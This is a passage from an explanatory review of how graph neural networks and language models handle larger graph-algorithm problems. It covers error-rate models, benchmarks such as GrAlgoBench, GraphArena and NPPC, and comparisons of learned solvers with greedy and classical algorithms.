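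Accuracy on communities fell by only about 2%. A node's features and neighbours give most of the information needed, and these look much the same in a larger graph of the same type. On triangles, GIN did well at the training sizes but failed on the larger graphs. GAT and GraphSAGE did not solve the task even at the training sizes. Two more elaborate designs, GPS and neural sheaf diffusion, kept their accuracy. GPS combines message passing with attention across the whole graph, and neural sheaf diffusion learns a separate transformation for each edge. Neural sheaf diffusion ran out of memory on the largest graphs.

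Van Langendonck and colleagues suggest that GIN overfitted to the graph sizes in training. A likely reason is that the number of triangles need not grow with the number of nodes. A random graph with average degree $d$ has about $d^3/6$ triangles in expectation at any size, so with an average degree of 10 it has about 167 at both 100 and 600 nodes. If a network sums a value over the nodes, and the nodes look alike in both graphs, its total is six times larger at 600 nodes. The graphs in the experiment have communities, which change the exact count, but the same reasoning applies if the number of communities stays the same. So even when nodes have similar surroundings, the readout for a question about the whole graph has to grow in the same way as the answer.

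### Conditions for carrying over, and the standard designs

The successful networks had a layer that matched the algorithm's non-linear step, repeated it as often as the path lengths required, and trained on graphs that ruled out other ways of fitting the data. Where any one of these was missing, accuracy fell on larger graphs, unless the larger graphs looked locally like the small ones and the question was about individual nodes. The requirements differ across GraphArena's four polynomial-time tasks:

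| Task | A matching message-passing step | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| Common neighbours | Add up marks placed on the two given nodes | One |
| Shortest distance | Pass a "reached" mark outwards from one of the nodes | As many as the distance |
| Connected components | Give every node a different label, then keep the smallest label among the neighbours | Up to the longest distance within a piece |
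| Diameter | Pass a separate mark outwards from every node | As many as the diameter |

GIN can match the first two, since its sum counts marks and a ReLU network can turn any positive count into 1. It lacks the minimum operation that the third needs. The fourth needs as many marks as there are nodes, so a network that stores a fixed amount of information per node can't track them all in a single run. GAT can match the second if its attention stays on the few neighbours that have been reached, which gets harder as degrees rise.

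The original GraphSAGE can take a maximum over neighbours, which is the right kind of step for shortest paths. But it rescales the vectors, which erases the size of a distance, and it samples neighbours at random, which may leave out the one on the shortest path. Both features would have to be removed for GraphSAGE to run Bellman-Ford.

Random starting values let aligned networks solve more problems. Nerem and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, describe a network that decides whether a path of four nodes starts at a given node. It gives each node one of four colours at random and looks for a path whose nodes all have different colours. Any one path meets this condition with probability 4!/4⁴, or about 9%, so if a path exists, 50 independent runs find one with at least 99% probability on a graph of any size. They also trained networks with random colours on graphs of 16 or 32 nodes to find edges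 whose removal would cut off a small group of nodes. These networks still worked on graphs of 512 nodes, and using more colours improved them. A comparison network whose nodes all started alike did no better than chance.

Some researchers report that standard designs carry over without such changes. Kempinski and Kachman (2025), in *Going with the Flow*, trained three GNNs (GAT, a version of GIN that uses edge features, and one other) to estimate how much each agent contributes to the flow through a network. They report accurate predictions on networks of 20 to 100 nodes that differed in size from those in training. The agents' shares always add up to 1, so the answers stay in the same range at every size, which removes one of the main causes of failure. A comparison with simply giving every agent an equal share would show how hard the task is.

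One objection to the aligned approach is that someone who already knows the algorithm could run it instead. Bellman-Ford is exact, needs no training and works for 62 steps. Wittig and colleagues accept this and describe the classical algorithms as a controlled setting for studying what networks can learn, not as something to replace. Nerem and colleagues see the trained layer as a building block for larger networks that calculate shortest paths as one part of a longer task. The case for alignment is strongest in such networks and weakest when the whole task is a textbook problem like those in GraphArena.

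GraphGym's GNNs used two rounds of message passing, had no minimum operation in their layers and were trained only on final answers, so their scores are weak evidence against the view that a network aligned with an algorithm carries over to larger graphs. But an aligned network needs a separate design and training set for each algorithm, and the strongest guarantees so far cover a few steps of shortest-path calculation. For most of GraphGym's 202 tasks, nobody has yet shown that a GNN of the right shape would learn the right procedure.

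## Why language models lose accuracy as the graph grows

A language model in text mode loses accuracy as graphs grow, even when their descriptions fill only a small part of its context window. In principle, it could run breadth-first search on any graph whose description fits in the window, because unlike a GNN with a fixed number of rounds, it can write out as many steps as a problem needs.

Tang and colleagues found that language models' share of infeasible answers rose almost continuously as graphs grew from 5 to 30 nodes. On the diameter task, which asks for a shortest path between the two nodes furthest apart, GPT-4o's share went from 16% at 5 nodes to more than 80% at 30. An answer to this task is infeasible if the listed nodes are not a shortest path between their own two ends, so most of GPT-4o's answers at 30 nodes were not a shortest path between any two nodes.

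Later models stay accurate on larger graphs than earlier models do, but their accuracy also eventually declines. The cause of the decline matters for predicting how much larger graphs can get before accuracy falls, because a longer context window would remove only some of the possible causes.

### Four possible causes

The model may have no general procedure. Worked examples in textbooks and tutorials mostly use small graphs, so a model could learn methods that work on those but fail on larger ones.

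Alternatively, the model may have the right procedure but occasionally make a mistake in carrying it out, such as skipping one of a node's neighbours. A larger graph needs more steps, so there are more chances to make a mistake.

The text describing the graph may also be too long for the model to use reliably. Each time the model needs an edge, it has to find it among all the others, and a longer prompt contains more wrong edges that it could pick instead.

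Finally, the model may run out of room to answer. Researchers usually limit the length of a response, and a response that reaches the limit before giving an answer counts as wrong.

All four produce a falling curve, so accuracy by graph size can't distinguish them on its own. Other data can:

| Cause | What the wrong answers would look like | What would change accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No general procedure | The same kind of mistake in every attempt | Showing the model how the method works |
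| Slips | Different mistakes each time, with some attempts correct | Fewer steps, or more attempts |
| Text too long | Edges that are missing or invented | Shorter text for the same graph |
| Output limit | Responses that stop before the answer | A higher limit |

### GrAlgoBench and its two ways of scoring

*Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) introduced GrAlgoBench, which has data on several of these points. Its 2,700 graphs have 8 to 160 nodes and are sampled from real networks such as Wikipedia links and city streets. Each of the nine tasks has 50 graphs at each of six sizes, and the answer is nearly always a single number.

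Three of the tasks suit checking every possibility: finding the highest degree, the heaviest triangle and the size of the largest clique. Three suit a search through the graph: counting the nodes within k steps of a given node, counting certain paths in a tree, and finding the diameter. The last three suit greedy algorithms and include finding the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all the nodes.

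Zhang and colleagues gave most models eight attempts at each problem and the most expensive ones four. They report the share of problems each model solved at least once and the share for which its most common answer was right. Qwen3-32B, a 2025 reasoning model from Alibaba, solved 87% of problems at least once on graphs of 31 to 50 nodes, 59% at 81 to 120 nodes and 47% at 121 to 160. Most models scored below 50% on graphs of more than 120 nodes.

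Counting a problem as solved if any of eight attempts is right makes the models look much more reliable than they are. On diameter problems with 51 to 80 nodes, Qwen3-32B was right at least once on 90% of the graphs, but its most common answer was right on only 23%. A model with a 25% chance of being right on each attempt would also reach 90%, since 1 − 0.75⁸ is 0.90. The diameter of a small graph is a small whole number, so a few rough guesses will often include it.

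Qwen3-32B's most common answer had an average accuracy of 98% across the nine tasks on the smallest graphs, and 85%, 63%, 43% and 27% at the next four sizes.

### How a small error rate produces a steep drop

Suppose that a model follows a correct procedure that handles each edge once, and that it handles each edge correctly with probability $q$, independently of the others. If any slip ruins the answer, then on a graph with $E$ edges

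$$P(\text{correct}) = q^{E}$$

With $q$ at 99.5%, the model makes one mistake in every 200 edges. These are the accuracies for GrAlgoBench's average edge counts, along with those for a less and a more reliable model:

| Nodes | Average edges | 99% per edge | 99.5% per edge | 99.9% per edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 18.5 | 83% | 91% | 98% |
| 16–30 | 44.5 | 64% | 80% | 96% |
| 31–50 | 90.1 | 40% | 64% | 91% |
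| 51–80 | 157.6 | 21% | 45% | 85% |
| 81–120 | 268.5 | 7% | 26% | 76% |
| 121–160 | 407.9 | 2% | 13% | 66% |

A correct procedure with a small, constant error rate can therefore go from 91% to 13% accuracy over this range. The decline is gradual, and it occurs even though no graph is too unfamiliar for the model. How quickly accuracy falls depends on reliability per edge. Accuracy reaches 50% at 69 edges for the 99% model, 138 edges for the 99.5% model and 693 edges for the 99.9% model, so cutting the error rate fivefold lets the model maintain the same accuracy on graphs with about five times as many edges.

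Qwen3-32B scored 98%, 85%, 63%, 43% and 27%, close to the middle column. These scores imply an error rate of about 0.1% per edge at the smallest size, 0.4% at the next and 0.5% at the three largest. The steady rate over the last three sizes fits the slip explanation well, although the scores are averages over nine tasks, and taking the most common of eight answers hides many slips on the easier graphs.

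A constant error rate per edge fits a stronger model from the same series less well. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 97% on graphs of 31 to 50 nodes and 58% on graphs of 81 to 120, which implies an error rate of about 0.03% per edge on the smaller graphs and 0.2% on the larger ones. Voting may account for some of that increase, because it helps most when single attempts are usually right. But each step could also get harder as the text gets longer.

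This error model is too simple in two other ways. Some slips do no harm. For example, missing an edge that lies on no shortest path does not change a distance. Also, some procedures handle each edge many times. The standard method for finding a diameter runs breadth-first search from every node, which on an average graph of 62 nodes and 158 edges means almost 20,000 looks along an edge. A language model that slipped once in 200 looks would almost never finish correctly, yet Qwen3-32B's most common answer was right on 23% of such problems. It must either slip far less often than that or, more plausibly, search from only a few promising nodes and take the largest distance it finds.

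Differences between tasks at the same graph size also suggest that the number of steps affects accuracy. On graphs of 121 to 160 nodes, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini, both 2025 models, each found the heaviest triangle in at least one attempt on 87% of the problems, but neither ever found the weight of the minimum spanning tree. A missed edge is unlikely to belong to the heaviest triangle, but a spanning tree of 139 nodes has 138 edges, and the model must choose them in order, keep track of which nodes they connect and add up all their weights. Both models solved at least 90% of the same spanning-tree problems when they could write and run a program, so they can write the algorithm as working code.

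### Mistakes in the written steps

Reasoning models write out their work, so researchers can look for the mistakes directly. Zhang and colleagues collected Qwen3-32B's wrong responses, had one language model divide each into sections, and another, OpenAI's o3-mini, label the errors in every section. Three postgraduates with programming competition experience checked a sample of the labels.

| Share of labelled errors | Search tasks | Greedy tasks |
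|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in carrying out the algorithm | 35.3% | 48.6% |
| Wrong or inefficient choice of algorithm | 5.5% | 5.7% |

The most common execution mistakes were updating a running result wrongly and leaving out a node or edge. Memory errors, in which the model adds edges that don't exist or drops ones that do, made up more than 21% of errors in both groups. Redundancy, or needless repetition, made up another 37.7% in the search tasks, but it wastes space rather than being a wrong step. Excluding it, execution accounted for nearly 60% of the mistakes on search tasks, memory for about a third and the choice of algorithm for about a tenth.

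These figures are strong evidence that Qwen3-32B knows which method to use. They are weaker evidence on whether its errors come from slips in carrying out the method or from the length of the text, since a model that misreads the edge list will also update its results wrongly. They also depend on one language model's judgement of another's reasoning. A model that names breadth-first search and then leaves out nodes may have learned how people describe the method better than how to follow it.

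Reasoning models often check their own work. Zhang and colleagues found that self-checking took up a large part of the responses of QwQ-32B, a related 2025 model, but that on most tasks fewer than 30% of the checks caught an earlier mistake. Most checks repeated earlier steps or added something irrelevant. If checks fail this often, they can't do much to lower the error rate per edge, and they lengthen the text that the model has to read back.

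### Longer text for the same graph

A larger graph needs both a longer description and more work to solve. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues made 50 graphs of 80 nodes and 200 edges for each of three tasks, then lengthened the nodes' names without changing the graphs. This increased the average prompt length from 4,000 tokens to 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000. On the heaviest-triangle task, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 100% at 4,000 tokens to 22% at 64,000, and that of OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B fell from 68% to 10%.

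The number of edges and the steps needed were the same at every length, so a fixed error rate per edge would have kept accuracy constant. The result shows that length alone lowers accuracy, but it is less clear how much of the drop on ordinary graphs length explains. Each prompt mentions a name about 480 times, once for each node and twice for each edge, so at 64,000 tokens a name is about 130 tokens long, the length of a paragraph. Scaling up from the shortest version, GrAlgoBench's largest ordinary graphs take only about 8,000 tokens, where length alone would probably lower accuracy much less.

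Other tests lengthened the text without using such strange names. Xu and colleagues described the same graph in all four of their text formats within one prompt, which made the prompt three to four times longer. GPT-4o scored 40.3%, against 47.6% with its best single format. Phi-4, a smaller Microsoft model, dropped from 44.9% to 34.6%. Xu and colleagues also review a 2024 study by Firooz and colleagues, which found that accuracy falls when related facts are further apart in the prompt, as one node's edges are in a long edge list.

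There is also evidence that dividing a graph into smaller pieces helps language models with larger graphs. In *GraphDC*, Li and Cui (2026) split a graph and gave each piece to a separate copy of a language model. Each copy answered a smaller question about its piece, including the nodes that link it to other pieces. A program then condensed each reply, and a final model combined the condensed replies with the list of edges between pieces. Li and Cui report that this beat the existing methods they tested, with the largest gains on larger and denser graphs.

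If the error rate per edge is fixed, splitting the graph should not help. At 99.5% accuracy per edge, the chance of handling four pieces of 100 edges without error is $(0.995^{100})^4 = 0.995^{400}$, the same as for the whole 400-edge graph, and the final model can make further errors when it combines the replies. A gain therefore suggests that the error rate per edge is lower in a short prompt than in a long one. Some of the gain may also come from the extra computation, since the method makes more calls to the model.

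On present evidence, slips and long text seem to be parts of the same cause. The model follows a roughly correct procedure, but it is more likely to make a mistake at each step when it has more text to search.

### Whether the text format matters

If reading the graph is part of the difficulty, the format it is written in should affect accuracy. Xu and colleagues found that the choice of format could change accuracy by nearly 30 points on a single task, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that performance is largely independent of format.

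Zhang and colleagues' evidence is much narrower. They tested one model, Qwen3-32B, on two tasks and on graphs of at most 50 nodes. Up to 30 nodes, the model solved 93% or more of the problems at least once in every format, which left little room for a difference. At 31 to 50 nodes, these were the results for the minimum spanning tree:

| Format | Right at least once | Most common answer right |
|---|---|---|
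| Edge list with names | 23.3% | 13.3% |
| Adjacency list | 23.3% | 3.3% |
| Table of edges | 53.3% | 13.3% |
| Edge list with numbers for names | 53.3% | 26.7% |

Success rates ranging from 23% to 53% are hard to describe as independence. The percentages look like counts out of 30 problems, so some of the difference may be chance, but 7 successes against 16 is a large gap even for such a small sample.

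Xu and colleagues' results by model suggest why format can seem either important or unimportant. The gap between a model's best and worst format was 2.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B, which did badly in every format, and 9.2 points for QwQ-32B. It was only 2.8 points for o3-mini and 1.9 for DeepSeek-R1, the two strongest models they tested. Format has little effect when a model can hardly do the task or can do it easily, and the most effect in between. As graphs grow, the task stops being easy for strong models, so format may start to matter more for them at sizes that Xu and colleagues did not test. Most of their graphs have 40 nodes or fewer.

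### Responses that reach the length limit

Zhang and colleagues capped responses at 32,768 tokens. If a model spends 25 tokens per edge, one pass through a list of 408 edges takes about 10,000 tokens, and three passes nearly fill the limit. Models that repeat themselves and recheck their work could well run out of tokens on the largest graphs. The paper's error categories do not include unfinished responses, so it is unclear how many there were.

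If the same output limit applied to the test with lengthened names, some of DeepSeek-R1's fall to 22% could come from that limit rather than from difficulty in reading. At 130 tokens a name, a response could hold only about 250 names, so a model that kept writing names in full would run out of space before it had copied the 400 names in the edge list.

In GraphArena, Tang and colleagues set no cap on response length, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a readable answer to every large polynomial-time problem. Its accuracy was still more than 20 points lower on the large graphs than on the small ones.

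### Transformers trained on graph search from scratch

The training data of commercial language models are secret, so researchers who want to know whether a model can learn a general procedure may train their own transformer, the type of network behind these models, only on graph problems. Saparov and colleagues did this in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2025). Xu and colleagues cite that paper for limits that depend on the training data and the size of the graph.

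Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers to find connections in graphs, with a practically unlimited supply of examples. With a suitable mix of training graphs, the networks learned to search. The researchers then traced the computation inside the trained networks and found that it worked on every node at once. For each node, the network builds up the set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges sets that earlier layers made.

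On a chain of nodes, merging sets can double the distance covered in each layer. If every node's set reaches two steps ahead, merging it with the sets of the nodes inside it reaches four steps, and the next layer can reach eight, while a GNN would gain one step per round. But a transformer with a fixed number of layers can still cover only a limited distance, so this procedure is not correct for graphs of every size.

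The networks also had more trouble learning the task as the graphs got larger, and neither adding parameters nor letting them write out intermediate steps solved the problem. This is the best evidence for the first explanation, that a model may fail on large graphs because it never learned a procedure that works on them during training. The evidence has limited relevance to commercial models because they are vastly larger, their training data includes descriptions of the algorithms, and their training rewards long written reasoning.

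Written reasoning matters in practice. When Zhang and colleagues switched it off in Qwen3-32B, the share of problems the model solved in at least one attempt fell from 87% to 57% on graphs of 31 to 50 nodes, and its most common answer was right on only 23% of them. Without written steps, the model has to do most of the search within its layers, as Saparov and colleagues' networks did.

In two experiments on models from 2024, Tang and colleagues added worked examples, with the reasoning written out, to the prompts for diameter and connected components. The results give mixed evidence on whether models make errors because they don't use the right method. One example greatly improved DeepSeek-V2 on connected components, so that model either lacked the method or wasn't using it. GPT-4o barely improved, so its errors must have had another source.

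They also gave GPT-4o-mini repeated attempts at three tasks on large graphs, with a program to check its answers and keep the best one. Answers that broke a task's rules became much rarer, but accuracy improved mainly on the simpler tasks, such as connected components. If occasional mistakes had been the only problem, more attempts should have improved accuracy on all three. On the harder tasks, the model could eventually give a valid answer but had no reliable way to find the best one.

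### Where the drop begins for newer models

GrAlgoBench tested models from 2025 or earlier, so its results don't show where accuracy drops for models at the end of 2026. Developers report more recent results on GraphWalks, a test introduced by OpenAI. It fills the prompt with a list of edges between nodes named with long, meaningless strings of hexadecimal digits. The model must either carry out breadth-first search from a given node to a given depth or list a node's parents, the nodes with an edge leading to it.

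Breadth-first search scores are now high on prompts below 128,000 tokens. AI Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, lists OpenAI's o3 at 77.3% in April 2025, GPT-5 at 78.3% in August, GPT-5.2 at 94% in December and GPT-5.4 at 93% in March 2026. If each edge takes 30 tokens, 128,000 tokens hold about 4,300 edges, ten times as many as GrAlgoBench's largest graphs have.

Above that length, the scores are lower and vary much more between models. LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS &gt;128k*, another collection of results, lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 80.0%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 61.5% and GPT-5.5 at 45.4%. For prompts of a million tokens, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, lists that model at 79.4%, Mythos Preview at 74.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 68.1%. Mythos Preview's two scores come from different reports, so only scores within one report are safe to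 compare.

For the strongest models of 2026, the drop on this test begins somewhere beyond 128,000 tokens, and it is much larger for breadth-first search than for finding a node's parents. According to *Section 6*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, that model scored 97.7% on finding parents and 80.0% on breadth-first search in prompts of 256,000 to a million tokens. Finding a node's parents takes one pass through the list, while breadth-first search needs a new lookup for every node it reaches. Ten lookups in a row at 97.7% each would all succeed about 79% of the time. The real number of lookups varies from problem to problem, but the comparison shows that a model can be very good at finding one fact in a long text and still score much lower when each lookup depends on the ones before.

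GraphWalks scores are poor evidence of how well a model will do on problems that use the whole graph. A search of limited depth may use only a small part of the edge list, while a minimum spanning tree depends on all of it. At 4,300 edges, a model would need an error rate of about 0.016% per edge to find a minimum spanning tree even half the time. That is about 30 times lower than the rate implied by Qwen3-32B's scores in 2025. Anthropic's more recent reports do not all include GraphWalks. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, lists only ProgramBench under long context.

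## NP-complete problems: learned methods against simple classical algorithms

A GNN or language model that beats the other on maximum clique may still do worse than a few lines of ordinary code. Sceptics of learned methods therefore think these methods should be compared with a fast classical algorithm on NP-complete problems. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022) argued in *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms* that any new method should at least beat a greedy algorithm, which takes the best-looking choice at each step and never revises it.

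For the largest independent set, the usual greedy rule takes the node with the fewest neighbours, deletes it and its neighbours, and repeats until no nodes remain. In the five-node example, it takes E, deletes D, and then takes any one node of the triangle A, B and C. The resulting set has two nodes, the most possible.

A common greedy rule for the travelling salesman problem is to go to the nearest unvisited city. Suppose four cities lie on a straight road at kilometres −2, 0, 1 and 5, and the trip starts at 0. Under this rule, the trip goes to 1, then −2, then 5, then back to 0, which takes 16 kilometres. The shortest round trip takes 14.

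### Hard problems at small sizes

GraphArena's largest travelling salesman problems have 20 airports. There are about 6 × 10¹⁶ different round trips through 20 airports, too many to check one by one, but the Held-Karp algorithm of 1962 avoids most of that work. For every set of cities and every city in the set, it stores the length of the shortest route that starts at home, visits the whole set and ends at that city. To add another city, it needs only these stored lengths, because the order of the earlier cities no longer matters. With 20 cities, this takes about

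$$20^2 \times 2^{20} \approx 4 \times 10^8$$

steps, which a laptop can do in seconds. The clique, independent set and vertex cover problems are small enough for a computer to check every subset, about 10⁹ at most. The two molecule tasks are harder to search by brute force, since there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to match 20 atoms with 20 others.

So at this size, a language model fails on most of these tasks because it has to write out its search as text, not because they are NP-complete. At one Held-Karp step per token and 100 tokens a second, it would need about seven weeks to solve a 20-city travelling salesman problem. Reasoning models of early 2025 wrote perhaps 20,000 tokens on a hard problem, about 1/20,000 of the number needed.

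A model in text mode therefore has to take shortcuts. Tang and colleagues observed that the language models in GraphArena usually used greedy methods for these tasks and sometimes used better approximations. A greedy program is a natural baseline for these models because it carries out much the same method without mistakes.

### Language models against random, greedy and approximation algorithms

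Tang and colleagues compared each language model's answers with those of three fast programs. One produces a random answer that obeys the rules, one is greedy, and one is an approximation algorithm, which uses a more advanced method designed for the problem. These are the percentages of large problems on which two 2024 models won and lost, with ties making up the rest:

| Task (large graphs) | Model | Won / lost against random | Won / lost against greedy | Won / lost against approximation |
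|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6 / 0.4 | 33.2 / 58.4 | 20.8 / 78.2 |
| Travelling salesman | GPT-4o | 95.2 / 4.8 | 18.8 / 77.0 | 10.6 / 88.8 |
| Graph edit distance | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4 / 16.8 | 52.4 / 34.4 | 35.6 / 59.0 |
| Graph edit distance | GPT-4o | 94.6 / 4.0 | 49.6 / 32.2 | 34.2 / 62.0 |
| Maximum independent set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25.2 / 73.8 | 0.0 / 92.2 | 0.8 / 90.4 |
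| Maximum independent set | GPT-4o | 29.8 / 69.2 | 0.0 / 94.6 | 0.4 / 91.4 |
| Minimum vertex cover | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.6 / 91.4 | 8.0 / 91.4 | 7.4 / 91.6 |
| Minimum vertex cover | GPT-4o | 19.0 / 79.8 | 13.6 / 83.8 | 12.0 / 84.2 |

The sceptics are right about three of the four tasks. On the fourth, edit distance, both models beat the greedy program more often than they lost to it, but they usually lost to the approximation algorithm.

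The losses have different causes. Invalid answers seem to count as losses, since a model could hardly lose to a random independent set 69% of the time if its own sets were valid. Claude's vertex covers lost on about 91% of problems against each of the three programs, even though the programs differ in strength, which suggests that almost all of those losses were covers that missed an edge. Claude's few valid covers were nearly always at least as good as the greedy program's.

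On the travelling salesman problem, Claude lost to the random program only 0.4% of the time, so almost every tour it gave must have been valid. It therefore lost to the greedy program 58.4% of the time mostly because its tours were longer.

This also explains why Claude gave a valid answer to 51.9% of the large NP-complete problems but the best answer to only 7.2%. Any order of the airports is a valid round trip, but usually only one trip is the shortest. Claude's answers were valid on at least 99.6% of the travelling salesman problems and 83.2% of the edit-distance problems. These two tasks alone contribute more than 30 of the 51.9 points, which is an average over six tasks. GPT-4o-mini beat the random program on 70.6% of the large travelling salesman problems but never found the shortest tour. Accuracy does not distinguish a tour that is 1% too long from one that is 50% too long, so comparing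 with a greedy program is more informative on such tasks.

None of the ten language models beat the greedy program on more than 0.4% of the independent set problems, whether the graphs were small or large. GPT-4o-mini found an optimal set on 42.8% of the small graphs and tied with the greedy program on the same percentage. Whenever it found an optimal set, the greedy program had found one too. The greedy program also did slightly better than the more advanced approximation algorithm.

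Llama-GT, the small model trained on GraphArena's tasks, later scored 90% on the large independent set problems. If a greedy rule nearly always finds the best set in these small pieces of social networks, that score is weak evidence that Llama-GT can search, because it may have learned a rule close to the greedy one.

### Language models on harder and harder problems

GraphArena's problem sizes are fixed, so a strong enough model could eventually solve everything in it. *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced NPPC, a benchmark that can generate instances of any size. It covers 25 NP-complete problems, and the researchers tested language models on 12 of them, including vertex cover, graph colouring and the travelling salesman problem.

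The problems are posed in their yes/no form, but the model must also give a solution. For the travelling salesman problem, for example, it has to give a tour no longer than a stated length. The generator ensures that a solution exists, and a short program checks the answer, so no exact algorithm is needed to find the best answer, as it is in GraphArena.

Each problem has ten difficulty levels, and each model attempted 90 new examples at each level without tools. The models were from 2024 and early 2025 and included OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Accuracy fell with difficulty on all 12 problems, to around 10% or less at the hardest level in almost every case.

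Success rates at level 10 reveal little, because Yang and colleagues calibrated the levels on language models. They first set the problem sizes by hand, then used the models' success rates to fix a scale on which level 1 means more than 90% success and level 10 less than 10%. A stronger model would need a new scale. The differences between models at the same level are more informative. On 3-SAT, which requires choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause of three terms has at least one true term, the success rates of most commercially hosted models fell from at least 80% to nearly zero as the level rose. DeepSeek-R1's rate fell more slowly, though it too ended at 15% or less.

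Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the main exception. On the shortest common superstring problem, which asks for a short string containing every string in a given list, it still scored above 50% at level 10, where the prompts exceeded 50,000 tokens and every other model scored below 20%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to Claude's skill with long text.

Response length also helps explain why language models fail on larger graphs. If a model searched fully and made only occasional slips, its responses should keep getting longer as the problems grew. Responses from models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead got longer at first and then shorter.

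DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning suggests that it gave up searching. On a 40-node vertex cover problem, it wrote that a check would take too long and assumed the result. In other failures, it ended with what it called an educated guess or went back to the node list from the prompt's solved example, which was for a different graph.

Some failures are weaker evidence about reasoning. QwQ-32B had a limit of 7,500 tokens, and most of its errors on 3-SAT were responses without a readable answer, mainly because it reached that limit.

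### The 2022 dispute over graph neural networks and greedy algorithms

GraphArena's GNNs output only a number, but other GNNs produce full solutions that researchers can compare with a greedy program's. In 2022, Martin Schuetz and two colleagues at Amazon published a method in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that trains a new network for each graph it has to solve. For the largest independent set, the network gives every node $i$ a value $p_i$ between 0 and 1, and training minimises

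$$-\sum_i p_i + P \sum_{(i,j) \in E} p_i\, p_j$$

The first term rewards marking nodes, and the second penalises every edge whose two ends are both marked. In the five-node example with $P = 2$, marking A and E gives −2. Marking B as well adds a penalty because A and B are neighbours, and the total of −3 + 2 = −1 is worse. The network needs no solved examples, but it does not reuse what it learns on one graph for the next, so the question of generalising to larger graphs does not arise.

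Schuetz and his colleagues reported that their method matched or outperformed existing solvers and scaled to millions of variables. For independent sets, they compared it with one older approximation algorithm, which they ran on graphs of at most 500 nodes.

Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi then ran the greedy rule on the same kind of random graph, in which every node has the same number of neighbours. With five neighbours per node, it found independent sets 6% larger than the GNN's. On a graph of a million nodes, it ran on a laptop and was more than 10,000 times faster than the GNN.

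In their reply, Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2023) argued that these graphs were sparse and that greedy algorithms are expected to do well on sparse graphs. They also replaced the original GNN with GraphSAGE, raised $P$ from 2 to 10, and simplified the step that checks the solution, so the factor of 10,000 overstates the gap for the newer version. The new network matched the greedy rule on graphs with three neighbours per node, reaching about 94.7% of the theoretical upper limit, but a small gap remained on graphs with five.

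Matching the greedy rule is a modest result, because other classical methods do better. Simulated annealing, which makes random changes and gradually accepts fewer bad ones, reaches 98.4% of the limit on graphs with three neighbours per node. On a graph of 100,000 nodes, it finds about 44,800 nodes, compared with 43,100 for the greedy rule. Schuetz and colleagues countered that such methods usually can't handle millions of variables.

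In a second reply, to a similar criticism, Schuetz and colleagues also maintained that GNNs can beat greedy algorithms on hard, dense graphs. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi doubted this but agreed that sparse graphs are a weak test. They proposed testing on random graphs with more than 16 neighbours per node, where good solutions become much harder to find. When nodes have very many neighbours, no known efficient algorithm finds independent sets more than about half the size of the largest.

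### Learned solvers on denser and larger graphs

Wu, Zhao and Arora (2025) tested the claim about dense graphs directly in *Unrealized Expectations*. They compared four newer learned solvers, all built on GNNs, with the greedy rule and with KaMIS, a classical solver for independent sets.

KaMIS alternates between greedy choices, local changes to the current set and reductions, which are simplifications that cannot make the best answer worse. For example, a node with only one neighbour belongs to at least one largest independent set, so the solver can add it to the set immediately. In the five-node example, it can add E this way.

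These are the average sizes of the sets that the methods found on random graphs:

| Nodes | Neighbours per node | Greedy | KaMIS | Best learned method | DIFUSCO (learned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 29.3 | 30.5 | 30.4 | 30.3 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 303.3 | 316.1 | 311.7 | 303.9 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 60.6 | 66.6 | 63.9 | 55.4 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 22.3 | 25.8 | 22.6 | 20.9 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 73.5 | 80.8 | 73.9 | did not run |

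On small, sparse graphs, the best learned method nearly matches KaMIS and beats the greedy rule. On dense graphs, where learned methods were expected to have the advantage, the best one barely beats the greedy rule, and DIFUSCO, which generates a whole solution at once, does worse than the greedy rule.

Size generalisation doesn't explain these failures, because Wu and colleagues trained the learned methods on 4,000 graphs with the same size and density as the test graphs, with a few exceptions that this table omits. The methods had up to 96 hours of training on powerful graphics processors, while KaMIS ran on a single processor thread. Within these limits, none of the four learned methods could train on graphs of more than 3,000 nodes, while KaMIS handled graphs with a million nodes.

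Wu and colleagues also examined how LTFT, one of the learned methods, makes its choices. LTFT adds one node at a time and never removes any. They turned each finished set into an ordered list of choices and compared it with the order in which the greedy rule would have made them. LTFT behaved much like the greedy rule, so its training had apparently rediscovered that simple rule.

On graphs from Reddit discussions and scientific collaborations, nearly every method, including the greedy rule, did about equally well. Wu and colleagues conclude that these real graphs are easy. GraphArena's independent set problems also come from social networks, which may be why its greedy program was so hard to beat.

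In *FrontierCO*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 16 learned solvers with the best classical ones on eight problems, including independent set and the travelling salesman problem. The test cases come from competitions and public collections, and those for the travelling salesman problem have up to 10 million cities. Each solver had an hour per test case.

Larger problems are not always harder. The "easy" independent set problems in FrontierCO have up to 8 million nodes. The "hard" ones have 1,150 to 4,000, but their structure makes good solutions difficult to find.

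The classical solvers were clearly ahead overall, although some learned methods did better in particular cases. The results of LEHD, a neural network that builds a tour city by city, depended heavily on the test. Its tours were 0.72% longer than the best on an older benchmark, but in FrontierCO its average gap was 10% on the easy travelling salesman problems and 77% on the hard ones.

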